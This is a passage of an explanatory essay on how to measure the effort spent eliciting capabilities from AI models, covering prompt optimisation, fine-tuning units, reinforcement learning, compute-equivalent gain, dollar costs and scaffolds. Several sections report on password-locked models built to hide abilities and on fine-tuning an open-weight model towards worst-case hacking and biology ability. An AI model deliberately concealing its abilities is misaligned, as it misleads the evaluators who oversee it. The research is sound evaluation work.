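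*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) uses a larger unit, one prompt tested on the entire validation set. Its method generates 100 prompts and fully validates 20 of them, compared with 30 for GEPA in their experiments. If the validation set had 300 questions, 20 units would equal 6,000 rollouts. The paper counts the training runs and the calls that rewrite prompts separately, so the count of 20 excludes all the work of producing the candidates.

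| Source | Unit of effort | Reported amount | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | One run on one task, with scoring | 1,839 to 7,051 per benchmark | Model calls that rewrite the prompt |
| Zhou and Cheng | One prompt on the whole validation set | 20 | Training runs and rewriting |
| *Barbarians at the Gate* | One iteration | Best at 68, cap of 200 | Number of tests in each iteration |

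The optimisers in the first two rows choose a prompt on validation data and then score it on separate test data, so a prompt that was merely lucky in validation shouldn't inflate their final results. A good test score is still weak evidence that the search would succeed again. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Prompt engineering by hand gained 2 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The researchers note that they ran the optimisation only once, which doesn't establish how much results would vary between runs. Part of GEPA's gain came from telling the model which answer format the scorer required, a change an engineer might have made in the first iteration after reading the failed answers.

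## How should fine-tuning be counted?

Evaluators can describe a fine-tuning run by its training examples, the tokens the model trained on, the parameters that changed, the training compute, or the hours people spent making the examples. Two runs can rank in opposite orders depending on the unit. Suppose two teams fine-tune a model with 20 billion parameters for a hacking test. One team has experts write 50 transcripts of successful break-ins and trains on them three times. The other downloads 50,000 multiple-choice questions about security and trains on them once, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

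| Unit | Transcript run | Quiz run |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 50 | 50,000 |
| Tokens processed, all passes | 3 million | 5 million |
| Different tokens the model learns to write | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| Parameters trained | 20 billion | 20 million |
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs |
| Hours spent making examples | 200 | 5 |

The compute figures assume about six FLOPs per parameter and token when every parameter changes, and about four when only a small add-on does.

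The quiz run has a thousand times as many examples, but the transcript run took 40 times as many hours to prepare. Both runs use about as much training compute as one 10-million-token attempt at a single task in the final test. If a team reported only compute, the five weeks of expert work spent preparing the transcripts would count the same as one extra attempt.

### How few examples can unlock an ability

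In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples it takes to recover an ability that the researchers know is there. They used password-locked models like those in *The Elicitation Game*, with about 7 billion parameters, and trained them to imitate a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers, without the password, and checked how close the scores came to those with the password. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

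On the three tasks with longer answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a whole written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, though on MMLU the results varied by subject.

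One example can be used in many steps of training, and the researchers got the best results by going over the same data many times. A report that gives the number of examples but not the number of passes leaves out most of that training.

Hidden abilities in ordinary models may take more examples to unlock. When the researchers built the lock into very small models from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data as when they added it later. They also trained their larger models specifically in most of the hidden abilities, which may have made those abilities unusually easy to unlock. Still, fine-tuning also worked best in *The Elicitation Game*, ahead of putting worked examples in the prompt.

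### Why examples are not equal

*Safety case template for frontier AI* warns that better demonstrations can improve performance, and that a state may have a private database of software vulnerabilities that evaluators can't match. In the password experiments, locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their hidden ability. Adding more examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

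Correct answers can be poor training examples. On the bug-explanation task, training on reference answers left the model well below its hidden level, probably because it couldn't imitate them closely. Training on answers from the strong version of the same model brought it very close to that level. The quality of examples therefore depends partly on how well they suit the model, which a description such as "written by experts" doesn't show. The safety case template mentions a related problem, in which a model can't follow the demonstrated method but could succeed with a strategy the evaluators didn't think of.

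The number of examples also doesn't measure the work of selecting them. A team might have a stronger model attempt a set of tasks and keep only the successful transcripts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, 1,000 training examples take 10,000 attempts. This may take the team few hours but many tokens. To judge such a dataset, a reader needs to know who or what produced the examples, how the team chose them, how many it rejected, and how closely the ones it kept resemble the test.

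### What the number of parameters measures

Training very few parameters can be enough to bring out an ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If the original model scored 40% and full fine-tuning raised it to 80%, training up to 100 parameters would raise the score to 60% at most, and training tens of thousands would raise it to 78%. The paper treats these parameter counts as upper limits on the minimum needed, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer.

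The number of trained parameters is a poor measure of the time or compute a team used, because the whole model still has to process every example. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) compares two ways of changing a model's style of answering. One trains 4,096 parameters that represent an invented word, and the other trains 3,407,872 parameters with LoRA. For short answers, one pass through the data took 50 minutes with the invented word and 80 minutes with LoRA, even though LoRA trained 832 times as many parameters.

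A percentage of parameters is also ambiguous. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) uses a small language model with about 4.4 million parameters but freezes the input embeddings, including the word representations, leaving 413,314 parameters trainable. Adjusting 4,133 independent quantities would count as 1% of the trainable parameters or 0.09% of the whole model. The paper also finds that an image classifier needed more adjustable quantities to learn 100 categories than to learn 10, although its size was nearly the same. The same number may therefore be small for one task and large for another.

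### Counting information in bits

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs from its examples. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, that answer carries log₂(1/p) bits for the model. An answer it expected with a probability of 1/4 carries 2 bits, and one it expected with a probability of 1/64 carries 6. The excess description length, or EDL, is

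EDL = (b₁ − L) + (b₂ − L) + … + (bₙ − L),

where bᵢ is the number of bits in example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the average number of bits in a new example after training has finished. If four examples carry 6, 3, 2 and 1 bits in turn, and L is 1, the model has absorbed 5 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 8 bits.

EDL can account for some differences between examples. If a model starts by guessing evenly among four options, one multiple-choice answer can add at most 2 bits, while a page of code can add far more. This fits the finding that MMLU took hundreds of examples and the tasks with longer answers took only a few.

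But EDL measures what the model gained rather than what the team put in. If the answers in the training data are random, the expected EDL is zero however long the training runs, because nothing the model learns will help with new examples. EDL also depends on the training method, so the same 50 transcripts can give different EDLs under different settings. A team can calculate it from the training log of the first pass and the final model's results on new examples. Outsiders who fine-tune through a provider's service may not get enough detail to calculate it.

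### Does any unit mark the line between eliciting and teaching?

With enough fine-tuning, a team gives the model a new ability instead of revealing one it already had. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that effectively supply the ability. It is reasonable to ask a model to translate like a professional, but not to give it a French–English dictionary. Fine-tuning data can also contain a dictionary, and after training it is hard to tell which words the model already knew.

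The number of training examples doesn't distinguish elicitation from teaching. In the password experiments, the researchers knew that all the abilities were already present, but recovering them took anywhere from one example to several hundred. Under a limit of 100 examples, recovering MMLU performance would have counted as teaching. Hours and compute don't distinguish the two either, since neither depends on what the model knew beforehand. The smallest number of trained parameters that works may be more informative, and *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests it as a possible test. But finding that number takes a series of training runs, and an ordinary report gives only the number the team chose to train.

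The most promising evidence for telling elicitation from teaching is how EDL changes as the training set grows. In elicitation, each further example adds less information than the last, whereas in teaching the amount per example may rise first. Suppose a model has to learn 50 unfamiliar types of software flaw and each example shows one type at random. It will need about 225 examples on average to see every type once, and until then it can't do well across the whole test. Examples that complete the set can therefore add more than the early ones. A model that can already recognize the 50 types only has to learn what the test requires.

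Donoway and colleagues preview experiments that found these patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports the same distinction on reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, and finds that a few bits from a single example are often enough to achieve a large part of a model's best performance.

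None of this provides a fixed number of bits at which elicitation ends. In the experiments, small add-ons such as LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when eliciting an existing ability, and above 1 bit when teaching a new one. For an add-on with 3.4 million parameters, these limits are 34,000 to 340,000 bits and more than 3.4 million bits, respectively. A run that absorbed 20,000 bits would be below both, so it could be either elicitation or teaching. Learning the required answer format can also produce an early burst of information that looks like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

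The pattern could help a team that fine-tunes on questions with known answers. It is unclear how well the pattern would work on long agent tasks, where a model may already know most of the steps and need to learn only a few. The framework also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.

For a test of dangerous abilities, the line between eliciting an ability and teaching one matters partly because it affects who could repeat the result. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to elicit an existing ability, while teaching a new one takes more information. But an attacker who has the right data can use a taught ability just as well as an elicited one. If elicitation includes abilities that people can easily give a model, "easily" has to be defined for a particular attacker, because a state with its own vulnerability database could easily teach a model things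 that an amateur couldn't.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. There may be no example answers to count. In one of their RL methods, Greenblatt and colleagues had a locked model generate 640 solutions in each round and trained it on the best 64. Over 50 rounds, the model generated 32,000 solutions, of which 3,200 went into training. The method recovered most of the hidden performance on code and bug explanations, where a handful of good demonstrations had also been enough. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

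The researchers also tried PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, but had trouble getting it to work. The number of solutions does not reflect any hours they spent on it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) used RL to estimate how dangerous OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could become in an attacker's hands. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and fine-tune it. To estimate the hacking risk, the OpenAI team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final score.

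During training, a model can attempt each of the 264 challenges many times. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, 10 attempts per challenge would generate 264 million tokens, and 1,000 attempts would generate 26 billion. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of attempts, the compute used or the staff hours. A graph shows biology scores rising during training, but its caption doesn't give the number of steps, only that the axis is linear in them. The paper gives a compute budget of seven figures in US dollars as an example of what the imagined attacker could afford, but it doesn't report what OpenAI spent.

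Much of the work in RL goes into the environment in which the model practises. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI gave the model a command line, security software and web access. To stop it from looking up the solutions, OpenAI used another model, o3, to list websites with solutions to each challenge, repeated the search a few times, and blocked those sites along with any page that contained the secret string. For biology, OpenAI had o3 insert errors into published laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. It also reused browsing data from an existing OpenAI product. The model card calls OpenAI's training software "field-leading", and another team with the same 264 challenges might get less out of them without it.

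Biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because its abilities improved. Both kinds of training data were in the same run, so even an exact step count wouldn't separate the effort spent on elicitation from the effort spent on teaching. On professional hacking challenges, however, the gain was within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on successful transcripts from a forerunner of o3 didn't help either. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to general weaknesses in agent work, such as poor time management, which gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to overcome.

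The OpenAI team also acknowledges that its training data was fairly small and might have led it to underestimate the model. If the report included the number of attempts per challenge and the score after each stage of training, readers could check whether progress had levelled off. The comparison with other companies' open-weight models has a similar gap, because the team didn't fine-tune those models and says it is therefore underestimating their worst-case abilities.

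## Can dollars or training compute serve as a common unit?

A team that used 200 engineer-hours, 500 training examples and 400 million tokens can't add those figures together without a common unit. The team might convert them to dollars, but the total would depend on wages and on token prices, which can change greatly within a year. Training compute might also serve, in the form of compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would improve the score as much as a given technique does. This lets researchers compare very different techniques, but it measures improvement, and two techniques with the same gain can take very different amounts of effort.

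### How compute-equivalent gain works

Let S(C) be the benchmark score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique in question. If the technique lifts a model trained with compute C₀ to the score S(C₁), then

compute-equivalent gain = C₁ / C₀.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure to compare techniques tested on different benchmarks. Score gains are hard to compare directly because ten percentage points on a mathematics test may be a much bigger achievement than ten on a quiz, and some benchmarks don't use percentages. In the paper's toy example, a technique improves performance as much as five times the training compute would. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs scores 40%, and that a better prompt raises this to 50%. If a model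 from the same family needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to score 50% without the prompt, the prompt has a gain of 5.

Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from other people's results and ran no experiments themselves. Where they could, they looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger one without it. For example, on a set of school mathematics problems, a small version of GPT-3 generated 100 solutions and submitted the one that a second model, called a verifier, rated highest. It outscored a version with about 26 times as much training compute and no verifier, so the gain was more than 26.

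Otherwise, they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds b points and the technique adds g points, the gain is 10^(g/b). For example, they estimated the gain from training a verifier on human checks of every reasoning step instead of only the final answer, which added 8 points. A model with 200 times as much compute had scored 20 points higher, so 8 points corresponded to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

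Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | About 2 to more than 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on several benchmarks, less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
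| Toolformer (fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | 1 to more than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Checking every step when training a verifier | About 8 | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| LATS (an agent that searches through possible actions) | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | About 5 to more than 67 | 10% | Unchanged |

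These figures come from older models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Current reasoning models already work step by step, so an evaluator can't expect the same gain from prompting them to do so.

### Why a gain doesn't measure effort

Checking every step took only 0.001% of the training compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take about 1,100 hours even at five seconds per label. Prompting a model to reason step by step required only a few worked examples, perhaps an afternoon's work, and had a slightly larger gain on some benchmarks (9, compared with 8). The gains alone don't show this difference in labour. Davidson and colleagues say they didn't estimate labour costs, and they don't offer the gain as a measure of effort.

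The same effort can also produce very different gains. One fine-tuning run gave Toolformer a gain of more than 20 on factual and mathematical questions but no significant improvement on translation, although the model had a translation tool. A team that works for 2,080 hours without raising the score has a gain of 1, the same as if it had done nothing.

A gain also wouldn't show that a technique was wasteful. If Kapoor and colleagues' comparison of LATS with simple retries also holds for the models in the 2023 survey, the two techniques have about the same gain, although LATS costs over 50 times more.

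The measure is more useful for estimating how far a model might improve after its evaluation. Davidson and colleagues recommend allowing for this improvement with a safety buffer, so that developers take precautions before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, since replaced, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached a warning threshold if it passed half the tasks. Knowing the typical gain could help a developer decide how large to make this buffer.

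Evaluators can also express effort as a share of the compute used in the model's original training. This works fairly well for fine-tuning but makes most tests look tiny. Running 100 tasks at 10 million tokens each, on a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token, takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is 0.002% of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, a common estimate for GPT-4's training. A limit of 1% would allow 500 such tests, and the 1,100 hours of labelling wouldn't count towards it. The limit would also rise whenever a developer trained a larger model, even if the attackers the evaluators had in mind were no richer.

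### Flat and unknown scaling curves

In the formula 10^(g/b), the slope b is in the exponent, so a small error in b can greatly change the gain. Suppose a technique adds 10 points. The gain is about 5 if a tenfold increase in training compute adds 14 points, 100 if it adds 5 points, and 10 billion if it adds only 1 point. A very high gain may therefore mean that more training barely helps on that benchmark.

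This happened with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on cleaned scientific papers. The fine-tuning and a majority vote among several answers produced an estimated gain of 1,200,000 on MATH, a benchmark of difficult problems, and 6 on GSM8k, a benchmark of easier ones. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

For many agent tasks, the gain is undefined. In the hacking task from the first section, a model without a command line can't reach the server, however much training it has had, so S(C) is zero at every C and no C₁ matches the score of the model with its tools. Davidson and colleagues left several agent techniques without an estimate for this reason. They suggest comparing one agent design with another, but had little data to do so.

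Even when the curve rises, outsiders may not know where a model lies on it. The estimated gain for LATS on programming problems is based on the assumption that GPT-4 had ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, but OpenAI has published neither figure. On HotPotQA, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 400 from a 39-point improvement and a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. They calculated that slope from only two models. If it were 20 points, the gain would be about 90.

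The result can also depend on the direction of the comparison. Suppose that models trained with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOPs score 30%, 40% and 50%, and that a technique raises the first to 35% and the second to 50%. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the technique raises the score as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. But a developer that uses the technique to keep the score at 40% with less training compute can reduce that compute by a factor of only about 4.6. Both numbers are reasonable measures of the gain, and they are equal only if the technique is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale.

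Researchers also cannot safely multiply the gains of several techniques. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when techniques address the same task. Yet the highest figure in their main summary, more than 3,900 for InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions, is the product of separate gains of 30 and 130. That figure is also based on human preferences, which the training aimed to satisfy. The same training brought no gain on many other language benchmarks.

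Controlled experiments would avoid some of these problems. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an experiment that added algorithmic improvements to a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters, and measured how much extra compute the model would need to do as well without them. An outside evaluator can't do this with a frontier model because it would require training a whole family of them. Eli and Joel, who extended the 2023 survey into a forecast for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, list problems with the metric among the forecast's main limitations and recommend testing techniques directly on benchmarks of dangerous abilities.

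### Reasoning models and the price of thinking longer

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI also estimated the gain from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of ordinary models with different amounts of training compute, then read off how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Across several models and benchmarks, most estimates were between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10.

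An S-shaped curve is more realistic than a straight line because scores can't exceed 100%, but it makes the compute gain very sensitive to small score differences near the top. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a correct answer. A model at 50% would reach 75% with 10 times the compute, 90% with 100 times and 96% with 1,000 times. The six points between 90% and 96% would then count as a tenfold gain in compute, though a few badly written questions could easily account for part of that difference.

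Training a model to reason is mostly the developer's work, but evaluators choose how long it may think. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over its predecessor tended to be larger when Epoch gave it more tokens, and about half of the gain came from the longer thinking. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens as the model's normal mode. An evaluator who quotes a gain therefore has to state the token budget.

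Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, expected that on most language tasks, 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could make up for a tenfold reduction in training compute. On tasks where a program can easily check the answers, such as coding and formal proofs, a million times as much inference compute could replace about a thousandfold increase in training compute.

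MIRI describes its own result as consistent with this. It reports a rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude on GPQA Diamond, the source of the factor of 25 in the section on inference compute. However, the token counts it gives for this comparison, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Token counts also don't account for differences in computation per token. If the model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many parameters, each of its tokens takes a third as much computation, and the factor falls to about 5.

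AlphaCode's results show how much the choice of baseline matters. A model with about 300 million parameters and a million tries at each problem outscored a model with 9 billion parameters, about 100 times as much training compute, and 1,000 tries. The small model used 1,000 times as much inference compute as it would have with 1,000 tries, but only about 33 times as much as the larger model, whose tries each took about 30 times as much compute. Someone could report either figure as the extra inference needed to make up for a hundredfold reduction in training compute.

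An evaluator can't apply any of these rates to a new test without checking that more tokens improve scores on it. Going from 400,000 to 10 million tokens might help as much as a tenfold increase in training compute on one benchmark, but it would add almost nothing on HealthBench, where scores in the AISI study levelled off within 16,000 tokens. MIRI also compared two OpenAI models of different sizes and found that the larger one gained about five times as much per extra token on a scientific coding benchmark, while the smaller one gained more on a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

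### Adding up dollars

Unlike compute-equivalent gain, a dollar total measures what a team put in. The simplest version is

cost = wages × hours + token price × tokens + hardware + data.

The engineer from earlier completes ten tuning cycles in 70 hours and uses 300 million tokens on development runs. The final test takes another 100 million. At $100 an hour and an average of $2 per million tokens, the total is $7,000 + $800 = $7,800. If an AI agent does the tuning, with 10 hours of human work and 300 million more tokens, the total is $1,000 + $1,400 = $2,400. The automated team uses fewer hours but more tokens, and dollars combine the two into a single total, which is about a third of the engineer's.

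That answer depends on the prices. At $20 per million tokens, both approaches cost $15,000, and at $40 the automated one costs more, even though each team's work is the same at both prices.

Wages cause a similar problem. The 70 hours cost $3,500 at $50 an hour and $14,000 at $200, and the difference may reflect skill, the local labour market or whether the rate includes office space and management. If experts volunteer their time, or a developer gives an evaluator free access to a model, the evaluator records no cost for work or computation that others would have to pay for. Evaluators could fix this by using market wages and list prices and saying so in the report.

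Hardware is harder to price when a team owns it. Suppose a team buys a server for $40,000, expects to use it for 20,000 hours, and needs it for 1,000 hours of fine-tuning. It could report $2,000 as its share of the purchase price, or $3,000 if renting a similar server would cost $3 an hour. A team that bought the server just for this project might report all $40,000. A dollar total is therefore most useful when the hours, tokens and machine time are listed next to the prices, so that readers can recalculate it.

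### Why a dollar figure expires

Such a list matters because prices change quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, at different rates for different tasks. MIRI cites an Epoch estimate that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. An ability that costs $1,000 to demonstrate today would cost $20 in a year at the median rate, $111 at the slowest and $1 at the fastest.

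MIRI's own estimate covers the cost of running a whole set of benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. This cost, which also reflects how many tokens each model uses, fell by a median of 73-fold a year. When MIRI weighted its estimates by their precision, the decline was 32,000-fold a year, or 27-fold after it removed one group of models that included the unusually expensive o1. The cost is clearly falling fast, but these estimates vary too much to be used to adjust an old dollar figure the way one would adjust a wage for inflation.

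Wages don't fall the way token prices do, so the relative cost of methods changes too. At $20 per million tokens, tuning by hand and tuning with an agent both cost $15,000. If a model that does equally well costs one fiftieth as much a year later, tuning by hand costs $7,160 and tuning with an agent costs $1,280.

New models can cost more per token than the ones they replace. GPT-6 Astra's prices are about twice those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same dollar budget buys about half as many tokens. The price of a fixed level of performance is falling, but evaluators usually want to test the best model available, so their costs may not fall.

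### $300 per problem

Epoch AI encountered this price difference in September 2026, when it published a benchmark with a dollar limit. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. It gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work. Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the others solved none.

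OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so the software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost from the token counts and excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. They couldn't have corrected the mistake from the dollar totals alone.

The correction is imperfect because an agent may work differently when it knows how much of its budget is left. When Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 remaining.

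Epoch also made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Over all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems.

| | Official run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 2 | 5 |
| Reported compute cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Cost per solved problem | About $10,000 | About $44,000 |

The $20,000 appears to be what the run would have cost with a correct $300 limit. The 65 attempts that ended without a proof would alone have cost about $36,000 at Epoch's actual prices.

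According to the table, the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each, but the cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost $1,586 in total. A company that reported only the five solutions and what each successful attempt cost could make the effort look about 140 times smaller than it was. Most of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 completed attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved.

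These results don't isolate the effect of a larger budget, because Epoch also changed the agent set-up and the number of attempts. All three additional problems cost more than $300 to solve, which suggests that the spending limit mattered. Luck mattered too, since Astra solved one problem six times at costs from $47 to $271. One solution cost $1,384 and took 84 hours, so it would have exceeded the 72-hour limit even without a spending limit.

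The $300 also has to cover translating the argument into Lean, which can take much more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem, whose solution took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The limit applies only to running effort and excludes the work of building the agent, choosing the problems and checking their formal statements.

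Epoch AI limits each attempt at another set of unsolved problems to a million output tokens (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). This lets an expensive model write as much as a cheap one. A dollar limit would give each model the same budget, which makes the comparison fairer for someone choosing a model for a job. But a token limit is better for comparing results from different years, because it doesn't change when a company cuts its prices.

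By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Without knowing how many attempts OpenAI made and what they cost, readers can't tell how much of the difference between OpenAI's results and Epoch's is due to a better model and how much to a larger budget.

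### Spending as much as a person would cost

Researchers at METR have proposed tying the spending limit to the cost of human labour instead of a fixed amount such as $300. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr argues that evaluators should let a model use tokens until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until the tokens cost more than paying a person to do the same task.

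By this standard, some benchmarks allow far too little spending. WeirdML contains 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Its creator estimates that a person would need a few hours for each, which would cost hundreds of dollars, but agents spend at most a few dollars per run. If the person would cost $300 and a run costs $3, an evaluator could pay for 100 runs for the same money. joelbkr thinks recent models might come close to the maximum score with that budget, though nobody has reported testing this.

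In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. When OpenAI introduced it in 2025, people who had or were studying for PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. joelbkr accepts that the agents' shorter time limit may have been reasonable then, because the best models stopped improving after a few hours. Newer models can probably make better use of more time, so the old limit would make them look worse relative to people than they are.

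A larger budget won't help if the agent doesn't use it. On PostTrainBench, agents have 10 hours to improve a small language model, but several stopped after 2 to 4 hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. An evaluator may have to change the scaffold so that the agent continues or starts again. On METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, scores from single attempts typically levelled off over time, but the best score from many attempts kept rising. A scaffold could run those attempts one after another and keep the best, because agents can see their scores on most of these tasks.

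The cost of hiring a person is uncertain. If a task takes an expert three hours at $100 an hour or a slower worker ten hours at $50, the limit could be $300 or $500. For the Erdős problems, there is no sensible figure, since mathematicians had worked on many of them for decades without success. Evaluators would have to rely on the other part of the rule and wait for performance to level off, which might take more money than they have.

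A limit based on human wages allows more tokens as token prices fall. With a $300 limit, a model that costs $3 per million tokens gets 100 million tokens, and an equally good model at 30 cents gets a billion. This kind of limit suits an employer who could give the work to either a person or a model, but it is less suitable for testing dangerous abilities, because an attacker may be unable to hire a human expert at any normal wage. If a break-in would take $2,000 worth of a security expert's time, an attacker who can't find a willing expert might still pay $20,000 for a model to do it.

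## How should scaffolds and prompts built by others be counted?

The hacking agent Imperturbable took its developer 17 hours, but it started from scaffolds that other people had built. Earlier work that an evaluator uses but did not do is called inherited effort. Someone can download a mature scaffold in an hour and benefit from years of engineering, so the hours spent on an evaluation may greatly understate the work behind its score. A copied prompt raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since its author may have spent weeks testing one sentence.

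### Three conventions

Suppose a scaffold took its makers 5,000 hours to build. A team downloads it and spends 20 hours adapting it, and their model scores 60% with it. The same model scores 45% with a simple loop that the team wrote itself.

If the team counts only new work, it reports 20 hours. This is the right figure for the team's budget, and roughly what another team would need to repeat the test if the scaffold is public. But a company could exploit this convention by building a scaffold in one department and having evaluators in another report only the hours they spent adapting it.

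If the team includes all the past work on the scaffold, it reports 5,020 hours. This total is more informative when the scaffold is private, because anyone without access would have to rebuild it. Even so, rebuilding it would probably take less than 5,000 hours, since the makers also spent time on failed ideas and on features that the test doesn't need. An open-source project with hundreds of contributors is unlikely to have a record of their hours. The scaffold also relies on a programming language and an operating system, which took work to build. A team could inflate its total by downloading a huge scaffold and using a small part of it.

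The amount of work that went into building a scaffold is also a poor guide to how much it helps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares published results for Claude Opus on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. The deliberately minimal mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8%, and a set-up built on the full-featured OpenHands scored 77.6%. The comparison mixes two versions of Opus, so the gap may not be due to the scaffolds.

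Under the last convention, the team names the scaffold and its version and reports both scores, 60% with it and 45% without. Readers don't learn how many hours the scaffold took to build, but they can see that it added 15 points and can get the same version themselves. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that evaluators comparing models disclose the scaffold and either use the same one for every model or test every model with several.

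The score without the scaffold is easy to manipulate because it depends on what is chosen to replace the scaffold. In a hacking test, a model with no command line scores zero, so any scaffold would appear to have contributed all 60 points. A plain, public loop such as ReAct is a fairer baseline, and the team should also report which version of the loop it used.

Two scaffolds can also get the same score while solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks from CORE-Bench, in which they reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so each scaffold solved six tasks that the other didn't, and together they solved 38 of the 39. Some of those differences may be luck, but reporting only that one scaffold added nothing over the other would leave them out.

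### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

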